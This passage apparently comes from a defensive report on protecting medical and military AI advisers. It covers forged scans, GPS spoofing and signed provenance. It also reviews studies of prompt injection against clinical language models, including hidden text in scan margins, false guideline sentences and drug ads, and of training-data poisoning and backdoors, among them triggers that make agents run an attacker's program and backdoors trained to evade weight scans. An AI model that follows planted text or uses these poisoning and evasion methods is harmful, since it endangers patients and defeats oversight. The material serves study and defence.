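Missing signatures would matter less if radiologists could recognise a forged scan. Mirsky and colleagues tested whether they could in 2019, using CT-GAN, the program their paper is named after. It contains a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one makes fakes and the other learns to spot them, which pushes the first to make better fakes. The program cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, blanks the middle, and fills the gap with either a growth or healthy tissue that fits the surroundings. It then adds noise to match the scanner's grain and pastes the cube back. It needs no human guidance, so it could run inside a network with no internet connection.

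Three radiologists and a prize-winning cancer detection model read the same 80 scans. Researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed tumours from another 30, and the radiologists didn't know that any scans had been altered.

| Scans | Wrong readings by three radiologists | Wrong readings by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with added tumours | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with removed tumours | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
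| 20 genuine | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

After learning about the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans. The forgeries still succeeded for 70% of the added tumours and 90% of the removed ones, according to the paper's results section, though its introduction gives somewhat lower figures. The radiologists also mistook some genuine tumours for fakes. One of the radiologists picked out all ten cruder forgeries, in which software had pasted ready-made tumours into scans.

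Only three readers took part, but the pattern in the table is hard to explain by chance. It also shows why agreement between a radiologist and an AI adviser is poor evidence that a scan is genuine. Both read the same altered pixels and erred in the same direction.

Forgers no longer need to train a special model to fake an X-ray. The *Radiology* study described in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) mixed X-rays generated by ChatGPT with an equal number of real ones. Seventeen radiologists first rated the images for technical quality. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were fake, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Years of experience made no difference. They diagnosed the conditions shown with about 92% accuracy on both real and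 fake images, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, so a forger would usually get the intended diagnosis.

Four AI models judged the same images. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, reached 85% accuracy and GPT-5 reached 83%, but Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro did little better than guessing. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but image generators have improved too.

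In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more recent generators. Four radiologists, who knew that some images might be synthetic, caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real X-rays. They caught 56% of the fakes generated from a text description alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real, healthy person's X-ray. An intruder who wants to frighten a particular patient would use the second method on that patient's own X-ray.

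None of these studies tested people and AI working together. In practice, a radiologist sees the software's mark while deciding, and either could correct or mislead the other. In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) reviewed a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and found only 9 that dealt seriously with the human side. Their simulation suggests that an attacker does better by waiting until the user trusts the AI before interfering with it. The simulation had no human participants, so the result needs to be tested with real doctors before it can be applied to them.

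### What a tamper alarm is worth

A hospital might instead buy software that inspects every image for signs of forgery. Suppose it catches 95% of altered images and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine ones, which is far better than the radiologists managed. Suppose also that intruders have altered 1 image in 10,000. In a million images, the numbers work out like this:

- Of the 100 altered images, the software flags 95.
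- Of the 999,900 genuine images, it flags 9,999.

The hospital gets 10,094 alarms, of which only 95 are correct (0.94%, or about one in 106). Genuine images so outnumber altered ones that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If the radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study screened for tampering at the same rate of forgery, they would reject about 760 genuine images for every 10,000 they read, and would miss the one altered image more often than not.

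An alarm like this can justify a quick second check, such as comparing the flagged image with the copy still on the scanner, but not calling the police or even delaying a treatment. If the second check has the same accuracy and errs independently of the first, both will flag about 90 real cases and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are right. Independence is essential because two detectors trained on the same collection of fakes will probably flag the same genuine images by mistake, in which case the second adds little.

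The hospital can also run the detector only on images that are more likely to be forged, such as scans of a politician or unsigned files from outside. If 1 in 100 of those is altered, about half the alarms will be correct even without a second check. But the 95% is unlikely to hold for long against a capable opponent, because a forger who obtains the same software can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

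The same arithmetic applies to signature checks. Zhang and colleagues note in their draft that some ways of repackaging compressed pixel data can invalidate a signature without changing the picture. If routine processing breaks 1% of signatures, staff will face about 10,000 harmless failures per million images and learn to ignore them. But engineers can trace these failures to particular programs and fix them. If harmless failures fell to 1 in 100,000, a million images would produce 10 false alarms alongside the 100 real ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be right. A hospital should therefore run signature checks for a while without displaying warnings, and fix whatever breaks the signatures, before it asks doctors to act on warnings.

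### Sensors, positions and decoys

An army can sign a satellite photograph or a drone's video in the same way as a medical scan. But a drone that the enemy captures may still have its private key on board. Headquarters then has to cancel that key, and a unit with poor radio contact may go on trusting it for hours. Outsiders don't know how many military sensors sign their data, because researchers can't scan military networks as they scan hospital networks.

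A satellite-navigation position is easier to fake than a picture. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). The ordinary civilian GPS signal has no digital signature that a receiver could use to check that it is genuine. Military GPS signals use secret codes that an enemy can't generate, and Europe's Galileo system began signing the data in its free civilian signal in 2025.

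Replay attacks, in which an enemy records the genuine signals and rebroadcasts them a moment later, still work against both to some extent. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so delaying one satellite's signal by that time makes the satellite seem 300 metres further away. The signature covers the contents of the message, but the receiver calculates its position from when the message arrives. An AI adviser could then correctly recognise a missile launcher in a drone's video but place it one street away from its true location. The drone can guard against this by checking the position it gets from the satellites against its motion sensors, which need no outside signal but drift over time, or against landmarks its camera can see.

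Analysts also use photographs from strangers, which no army sensor has signed. C2PA, an industry coalition, has developed Content Credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust depends on the signer's identity, and trusted time-stamps let someone check years later that the signer's certificate was valid at signing. The system is voluntary, so a lack of credentials alone doesn't make a picture suspicious. Credentials also don't prove that a picture is authentic. Wikipedia's article *Content Credentials* describes a flaw discovered in a Nikon camera in 2025 that let people combine an unauthentic image with a real photograph and get a valid signature for the result, and Nikon revoked the certificates.

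Nikon could fix its camera, but no such fix exists for deception that happens in front of the lens. A signature proves which device produced the data and that nobody has altered it since, so a picture of a decoy can carry a valid signature. The fake radio call that Maurin made at Pokrovsk was likewise a genuine transmission from a real command post. Hospitals have the same problem when a technician picks the wrong patient's name before the scanner signs the file, or when a properly signed letter contains planted text that a language model follows as an instruction (prompt injection).

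To expose a decoy, an analyst needs a measurement that its builder didn't prepare for. An inflatable launcher can fool a camera, but it has no warm engine and reflects radar differently from a steel one. If the builder adds a heater and metal reflectors, the analyst may have to check whether the vehicle ever leaves tracks or takes on fuel. None of these checks is conclusive, but each makes the deception more expensive, and much of a decoy's appeal is that it is cheap.

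### From the model to the screen

Someone can also corrupt good advice after the model has produced it. To guard against this, the computer that runs the model should sign a package that contains:

- the finding and its exact position
- the score, with any warning about uncertainty
- the version of the model and the time
- the hash of the image that the model analysed

Before drawing a mark, the viewer checks the signature and recomputes the hash of the image on the screen. If the hashes differ, the mark belongs to another image, and the viewer should refuse to draw it. This catches a mark placed on the wrong patient's scan and an old all-clear that an intruder attaches to a new scan. Because the warning is inside the signed package, nobody can remove it in transit without breaking the signature. The version number helps where the model can change while the interface stays the same, as happened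 when the Pentagon ordered contractors to remove Claude.

DICOM already provides some of this protection. It includes a signature for structured reports, a standard format in which software can store its findings. Another signature lets a technician or physician sign an image under their own identity, which the system confirms with a login or smart card.

These protections don't help if the viewer is corrupt. An altered viewer can receive an intact package and still draw the box over the building next door, or show a green tick without having checked anything. The viewer has to be tested from outside the program. Technicians can load an image with a known mark and see whether the mark appears where it should, or open the same package in a different supplier's viewer. A strike planner should take the target's coordinates from the signed package rather than the map, so that a misplaced box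 can't change where the weapon is aimed.

Just before it starts treatment, a radiotherapy machine can compare the hash of the plan it has loaded with the hash of the plan the oncologist approved. An earlier plan that the oncologist approved would also have a valid signature, so the machine has to check that the plan is the patient's current one. The hospital needed the same defence against the two-year-old kidney result.

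## Stopping planted text from redirecting a language-model adviser

A referral letter with a valid signature can still contain a sentence that changes what the oncologist's language model recommends. The clinic that signed it may not have checked every line, and some lines may come from documents that the patient or an outside company supplied.

Ordinary software avoids this problem by keeping commands and data apart. If a clerk searches a well-built hospital database for a patient named "Delete All", the database looks for that name and deletes nothing, because it receives the command and the name separately. Language models "have no formal way to tell instructions from data" (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026, *What the model knows but does not say*). The program around the model joins the operator's standing instructions, the doctor's question, the test results and the letter into one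 long text, and the model produces its answer from the whole. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give the operator's part more weight than a document. But the markers are also text, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

Suppose the letter about the lung cancer patient with weak kidneys includes a false sentence between two true ones, saying that a specialist board has cleared patients like this one for a full dose of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys. The model processes that claim together with the kidney result. If the claim outweighs the kidney result, the model recommends the drug and may cite the board as a reason, so the oncologist sees an orderly argument with a false premise. An attacker could also put the sentence in a guideline that the model looks up, or in small grey letters in the black margin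 of a scan. In a headquarters, a similar sentence could appear in a captured document. Planted text is already in use elsewhere. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, mentions white-on-white text in a US court filing.

Planted text can be an instruction to the model, such as to leave a tumour out of a summary. It can also be a false claim that the model may reason from, such as a claim of board approval. A third kind is promotion, which favours a product and may contain no false statements. A filter can look for instructions because orders to a computer don't belong in a patient's record. A false medical opinion is much harder to find because it looks like the thousands of real ones around it.

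### Planted instructions

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (2024) reports what Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues believe was the first test of planted text in health care. They gave four models images of nine patients with obvious liver lesions, with and without text telling the model to describe the liver as healthy. GPT-4o missed 19% of the lesions without the text and 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 22% to 57%. Tiny or nearly invisible text worked about as well as large, clear text, so a radiologist looking at the same image might not notice the planted instruction. The test covered only nine patients, and the models are now several generations old.

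In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and a chatbot in 12 scenarios. With planted text, the model recommended the unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted when the patient asked a follow-up question.

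Those 108 conversations used small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The team then tested the leading models of October 2025 on one scenario, in which the planted text promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five. Fifteen runs of one scenario are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the problem wasn't confined to cheap models.

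The planted text in this study went into the patient's own message, as if malicious software in the browser had edited it on the way to the model. An attacker has a better chance of redirecting the model this way than with a line in a letter, because developers train models to do what the user asks. The study also applies the word "unsafe" to a wide range of advice. Five of the scenarios promoted red ginseng, for conditions from high blood pressure to cancer.

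*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compares attacks placed in the user's question with attacks placed in a document supplied with it. Of the benchmark's 9,697 items, only 1,226 are attacks, while 2,734 are ordinary harmless questions and 5,737 are borderline cases that test how a model balances safety against usefulness. A separate language model grades each answer for clinical harm from 0 to 4, and a grade of 3 or more counts as severe.

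Without any defence, the 13 models gave severely harmful answers to between 64% and 98.5% of the attacks in the question, depending on the model. For attacks in a document, the range was 1.6% to 64%. Document attacks more often led to moderate harm, and when that is included, every model failed on more than half of them. Models with extra medical training were no safer as a group, and several were much worse, though some of them are also small or old.

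These levels are probably too high, because the benchmark counts an unreadable grade as harmful and the grading model's output was unreadable in 27% of cases. If unreadable grades were more common for one route, part of the gap between the routes comes from the grading. MPIB tested 13 models that anyone can download, and none of the large commercial models.

### False facts

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that doesn't exist. Six models accepted and elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A typing error or a patient's faulty memory can also put a false detail in a record, so this matters even without an attacker.

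A model can elaborate on an invented disease without recommending a wrong treatment. To test whether a false statement changes the decision, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) built *MedMisBench* from 10,932 medical questions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, added one false sentence in favour of a wrong answer, and asked again. Across 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the added sentence overturned 51.5% of the correct answers.

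The commercial models in this study date from February or March 2026 and are newer than the ones the Asan team tested. With the models set to reason at some length, the false sentence overturned 36% of GPT-5.4's correct answers, 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 65% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Their makers have since released newer models, which may do better, but ability alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the unaltered questions, and letting it reason for longer made it slightly easier to mislead.

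The false sentence overturned 69.5% of correct answers when it was attributed to a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure, 65.2% when it was a plain statement, and only 18.5% when it was presented as the patient's own belief. So the models give some sources more weight than others, but in this test the only evidence of the source was the attribution in the sentence itself, and an attacker can easily write "according to the guideline". Invented rules and exceptions also did far more damage than irrelevant distractions.

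A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the cases. In 34 of them (38%), the model had adopted the false claim and given a wrong answer that could do serious harm. These cases show how bad the failures can be, but the 38% is not an estimate of how often they happen, because 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, well above the benchmark's average.

False facts also mislead models when planted in hospital records, which are messier than exam questions. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted fabricated recommendations into real discharge summaries, one in each. One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The nine models tested frequently repeated the fabricated advice.

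### Advertisements

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study published in November 2026 by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system. They tested whether drug advertisements influence language models' treatment recommendations. They gave 12 models 33 cases written by physicians, sometimes with a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share rose from zero to 100%.

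Many of these shifts were between reasonable treatments, and the advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations of bad drugs, so a doctor checking the answer for errors would usually have found none. The doctor usually wouldn't have seen the cause, because only 29.9% of the sampled written answers mentioned the advertisement. Practice Fusion's opioid alert worked in a similar way, since every entry on its menu was a real option. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's prescription changed.

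Labelling the advertisement was not enough to protect the model, and a fact-checker would find nothing false to reject. The operator therefore has to keep promotional material out of the model's input. A hospital can ask its supplier whether advertisements are fed to the model or only shown on screen beside its answer. It can also run the same cases with and without the material and compare the answers, as the researchers did.

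### Warnings and filters

The easiest defence is a sentence in the operator's instructions telling the model to be careful. In Omar and colleagues' test, a one-line caution that some of the information might be inaccurate cut the average rate of elaboration from 66% to 44%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the rate as cut "nearly in half", but the average drop was one third, although GPT-4o's rate did fall from 53% to 23%. A similar warning in MedMisBench kept 10 to 14 correct answers in every hundred from changing to wrong ones, but many still changed.

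Mount Sinai researchers also tested safety reminders against unsafe orders. Across 20 open models, harmful choices fell from 16.6% of answers without a reminder to 10.1% with one (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). The 601 cases concerned a person telling the model to do something dangerous, not text hidden in a document, so the figures don't measure protection against planted text. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, the study's preprint, reports that the models made harmful choices 14.3% to 16.0% of the time even when nobody pressured them. Most of the harm therefore had little to do with pressure, but the reminder still reduced it.

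A warning takes almost no extra computation, but it can make a model refuse too much. In MPIB, stricter instructions raised the share of harmless questions that the medical model Meditron-70B refused from 16% to 33%. They did not change how often Qwen-2.5-32B, a general model, refused.

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) has the best side-by-side comparison of defences, using 591 exam questions and eight kinds of planted text, two of them commands and six attempts at persuasion. The figures below are for MDAgents, a research system in which several copies of a model play clinicians and discuss the harder cases. An attack succeeds if it changes a right answer to the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted.

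| Defence | Attacks that succeed, Qwen3.8-27B | Attacks that succeed, Llama-3.3-70B | Right answers without an attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Repeating the task after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| Marking where the record starts and ends | 27.8% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, a filter that blocks the whole record | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
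| DataSentinel, another blocking filter | 18.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor, a filter that cuts out suspect text | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Separate check of medical judgments | 3.7% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Discussion among the copies of the model did not reliably protect against the attack. They all read the same planted text, so they made a common-cause error, a mistake that checkers share because they rely on the same data. With Llama, most of the copies agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records before the attack and in nearly two thirds after it.

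The filters mostly caught planted text that gave the model commands. A planted note that reported what a team of experts had concluded still succeeded 31% of the time with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against the existing defence that worked best on it. PromptArmor, the strongest filter in the table, flagged none of the planted texts from MedMisBench or MPIB. Blocking the whole record leaves the doctor with no advice about that patient, so an attacker who only wants to cause delay still succeeds.

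### Checking the judgments separately

The researchers based their own method, in the last row of the table, on a test of models that had followed the planted text. They asked the same model separately whether the patient's findings supported that text, and it rejected the text in 84% to 89% of cases. The model had enough medical knowledge to see the problem but didn't apply it while answering the main question.

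Their method turns this into a routine:

1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding (a symptom, an examination or a test result) or a judgment (a diagnosis, a recommendation or an instruction).
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgments supports the answer the system has just given. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model looks at the judgments again, alongside the findings but without the answer, and rejects those that the findings and medical knowledge don't support.
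4. The system answers again from the record without the rejected sentences.

In the lung cancer case, the finding "kidney function 32" contradicts the board's judgment approving full-dose cisplatin, so the sentence about the board should be removed. The checks cost about $2 per thousand records.

The defence's main drawback is lost expertise. Adding a true expert note to each record raised accuracy with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but the defence brought it back down to 93%. On the hardest set of questions, the true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. The checker keeps an opinion only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to discard a real specialist's advice on questions where the model lacks the information to judge it. A hospital could reduce this loss by exempting opinions that carry a named specialist's valid signature, though it would then depend on those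 specialists' accounts being secure.

Success rates of 4% to 7% are also still risky, because attackers can try many times and learn from their failures. If an attacker plants text in twenty patients' records and each attempt has an independent 4% chance, at least one works 56% of the time. When the researchers let an attacker see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times, the attack succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases despite the defence. The method also doesn't check the findings themselves, so detecting a false kidney result depends on the laboratory's signature.

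Hauke and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation in the language model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers. They used a second model to translate those numbers into ordinary sentences and a third to check the sentences. In one test, planted text made Gemma 3, an open Google model, leave the disease out of its summaries of 50 discharge letters. The third model detected 49 of the 50 cases from the translated internal state but only 2 from the summaries. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of these omissions.

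The method missed most cases in which the planted text imitated the markers that separate parts of the input and quietly promoted a blood pressure drug. The model recommended the drug in all 50 of these cases, and the judge caught 7 from the internal state and none from the answers. With Llama 3.3, the judge's detection rate was no higher than its false alarm rate. A hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet can't see the internal state, so the supplier would have to run the monitor.

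### Limiting what planted text can do

All of these defences need a model to recognise something suspicious. Others work even if it doesn't.

One defence is to let a model read the untrusted letter without letting it recommend anything. The reading model fills in a form with fixed fields, such as a diagnosis chosen from a list, a date and a number for kidney function. A separate model sees only the form and recommends a treatment. The form has no field for an order planted in the letter, so the order can't reach the second model. Sakib and colleagues' labelling step works similarly because it processes the planted sentence but can only output one of two labels.

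The form also leaves out much of what makes a letter useful. A list of diagnoses has no place to record that a patient refused chemotherapy after watching a brother go through it. If the designers add a free-text box, planted text can get through it. The form can also contain false numbers, so the program should take numbers from the laboratory's signed results and not from the letter. None of the medical experiments above tested this complete separation, so its benefit and the amount of useful information it loses are both unmeasured.

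Fixed rules are an older and simpler defense. Hospitals have long used ordinary code to warn about dangerous prescriptions, and the same code can check a language model's advice. If the signed kidney result is below a set limit, the program withholds a full dose of cisplatin, whatever the letter claims about a board. Planted text can't affect the rule because the text isn't one of its inputs. In the Asan researchers' scenarios, standard rules should stop thalidomide and methotrexate in pregnancy, and the opioid meperidine for a patient taking a type of antidepressant that reacts dangerously with it. They probably wouldn't stop ginseng for high blood pressure.

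Such rules are useful even without an attacker. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* tested current models on questions about diabetic children with high blood sugar. The danger is "stacking", which means giving more insulin while an earlier dose is still working. The best performer, Claude Opus 5.5, gave potentially unsafe advice in 34% of its answers to the basic questions. Failures became very rare when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal. A program could require the time of the last dose before it displays any advice about insulin.

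Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested rule-based checks on answers from five models in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*. Their program checked each answer for missing information, forbidden actions and inconsistency, tried to repair those that failed, and sent any it couldn't repair to a clinician. With a clinician available, at most 6% of the answers that reached users broke a safety rule, whichever model was used. Without one, as much as 50% of the weakest model's answers that reached users did. Even with a clinician available, fewer than half of that model's answers passed the rules, so much of the work went back to staff. More than 99% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers passed.

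An emergency physician then read 30 answers that had passed every check and judged 5 potentially harmful, including 2 that could be catastrophic. These 5 contained errors of medical reasoning, such as a misread laboratory result, that the rules weren't written to catch. The estimate is rough because it rests on one reviewer and 30 answers, but it clearly isn't rare for an answer to follow the rules and still be wrong.

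Operators can also limit the adviser's access and actions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a prompt that asks for a list of every patient diagnosed with HIV. If the adviser can open only the record of the patient under discussion, no prompt can make it produce that list. The adviser also shouldn't be able to place orders or send messages unless a person approves each one.

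Letting the model write in the record needs the most care. Doctors routinely copy old notes into new ones, so a false statement that the model repeats in today's summary can become part of the patient's history. By next year it would appear under the hospital's own signature, and the letter it came from might be hard to trace. A hospital can mark machine-written summaries and exclude them from what the model reads next time, though this means repeating some work. Restricting access keeps one bad letter from affecting other patients, but it doesn't improve the advice.

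### Captured and intercepted documents

The closest military equivalent is a language model that summarises captured papers, intercepted messages and social media posts for an analyst. Most people who write referral letters want the patient to get better, but the enemy writes much of what an intelligence analyst reads and can assume that software will process it first. A fake order left in an abandoned command post could include an instruction to the translation software.

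Checking judgments against findings would help less with captured documents than in a hospital. A hospital's findings mostly come from its own instruments, but the enemy may have invented both the sighting in a captured document and the conclusion drawn from it. Intelligence staffs commonly grade the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what it reports, which offers a partial solution. A system could store those grades outside the text and use only them to decide how much weight a document gets. Otherwise the model may go by how official the document sounds, as the models in MedMisBench did.

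The other defences carry over more easily. A model with no access to the target list can read each document and reduce it to a form with a unit, a place and a time. Fixed code can remove every site on the no-strike list from the ranking, whatever the documents claim. It can also hold back a nomination until data from at least one army-controlled sensor supports it. Under that rule, the army would miss some real targets, especially ones that move before a drone can reach them.

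Outsiders don't know how well any of this works in a headquarters because they can't run experiments on a classified network. All the success rates above come from medical material, and they vary too much between models for an army to rely on them. An army would have to measure for itself how often a planted line moves a site up or down the list and how often its analysts notice, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

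## Securing the model, its training data and its reference sources

An attacker who corrupts a language model itself has to succeed only once, and can do so before any doctor or analyst has used it, whereas planted text has to reach the model each time the attacker wants to redirect it.

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its answers) until it predicts the text well. They or a later owner fine-tune the pretrained model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to medical questions. A supplier then packages the model, sends out updates, and often connects it to a reference library that it searches when answering.

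Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns or looks things up, and anyone who can post on the web can attempt it. Someone with access to the finished model can edit its weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. An intruder at the supplier could send customers a model altered this way as a routine update. The supplier may also be dishonest, as Practice Fusion was. Even an honest supplier may pass on a model that someone else has corrupted, because clinical researchers often build on models that others have shared, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, since training one from scratch costs too much.

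### False medical facts in the training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested poisoned pretraining data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, they added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such an article in a web page's invisible code and post it when developers are known to collect pages.

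The false text made up only 0.001% of the training data. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by a modest 4.8%. About 27% of the medical concepts in the collection came from unmoderated web sources, so an attacker would have many places to plant false text.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks, probably because these tests consist largely of multiple-choice questions spread across a whole subject. A model can answer nearly all of them correctly and still write something dangerous about the few topics the attacker chose. The tests also don't cover basic points such as whether skull surgery needs anaesthesia. TechSpot reports that neither rewording the prompts nor further training on instructions undid the damage.

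Screening the answers worked better. The team's program picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks the claimed relation between them against a knowledge graph, a database of established facts such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful material, and 81.3% of its flags were correct. As with the tamper alarms for scans, the share of correct flags would be much lower in a clinic, where harmful answers should be rarer. If half the test answers were harmful, only about 1 flag in 24 would be correct in a clinic where 1 answer in 100 is harmful. The program also can't catch a slanted answer that contains nothing false.

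The study used a single training dataset, which Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for other doctors, considers a significant limitation. The size of the effect may well differ with other datasets. For a hospital, the more useful finding is that the benchmarks did not detect the effect, since suppliers usually advertise benchmark scores.

### How many documents it takes to plant a backdoor

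A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, added to a model during training, that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase, a symbol or a mark on an image. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found, however, that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended in gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish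 after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise, but 100 documents were too few. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their training data. One plausible explanation is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learned from the poisoned documents.

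The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where the team varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Clean data even helped the attacker in those runs, because it kept the backdoor from activating when the trigger was absent.

A doctor would notice gibberish at once, so this backdoor couldn't steer a treatment. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of small models, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger still made the agents download and run an attacker's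 program.

The results depended heavily on the trigger. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", but on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the effect of either trigger. An everyday trigger also saves the attacker work, because the victim supplies it. It could be the name of a drug in a hospital or the name of a town in a military headquarters, though nobody has tested those.

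These success rates took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. With 2,500 documents, the rare-symbol version worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So the figure of 250 applies to a simple backdoor, and a complicated one may need many more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about applying the figure to the largest commercial models. On the other hand, the file-path attack succeeded on only 13% of prompts with the smallest model in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and most commercial advisers are far larger than any model they trained.

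An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for public web comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by simulating the comments instead of posting them:

> 3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% survive filtering ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which is feasible with automated posting, and nearly 400 million pages to get 500,000 in.

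Evidence is mixed on whether later clean training removes the poison. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones under 15%. Hu and colleagues found instead that the backdoor persisted more in larger models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. These experiments used different poisons, models and training methods, so their results may all be correct. A buyer can't assume that a supplier's later training has removed the poison.

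A buyer also cannot rely on scanning the finished weights for backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker knew about the test and trained the model to evade it, the test found 0 out of 16, and the evasion did not weaken the attack. A clean scan therefore gives some reassurance against careless attackers.

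### What is measured and what is inferred in health care

The most detailed account of these risks in hospitals is the 2026 analysis by Abtahi and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, the source of the eight scenarios discussed earlier. Its headline is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. The figures in the paper have very different foundations:

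| Figure or claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 100 to 500 poisoned samples, with 60% to 95% success | Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly on general text, everyday photographs and simulations |
| 250 poisoned images are enough among a million scans | Inferred from those experiments |
| An attack stays hidden for 6 to 12 months, or for years | Expert judgement |
| One corrupt supplier affects 50 to 200 institutions | Expert judgement |
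| Disagreement between models would reveal the poison | A proposal that nobody has tested in a clinic |

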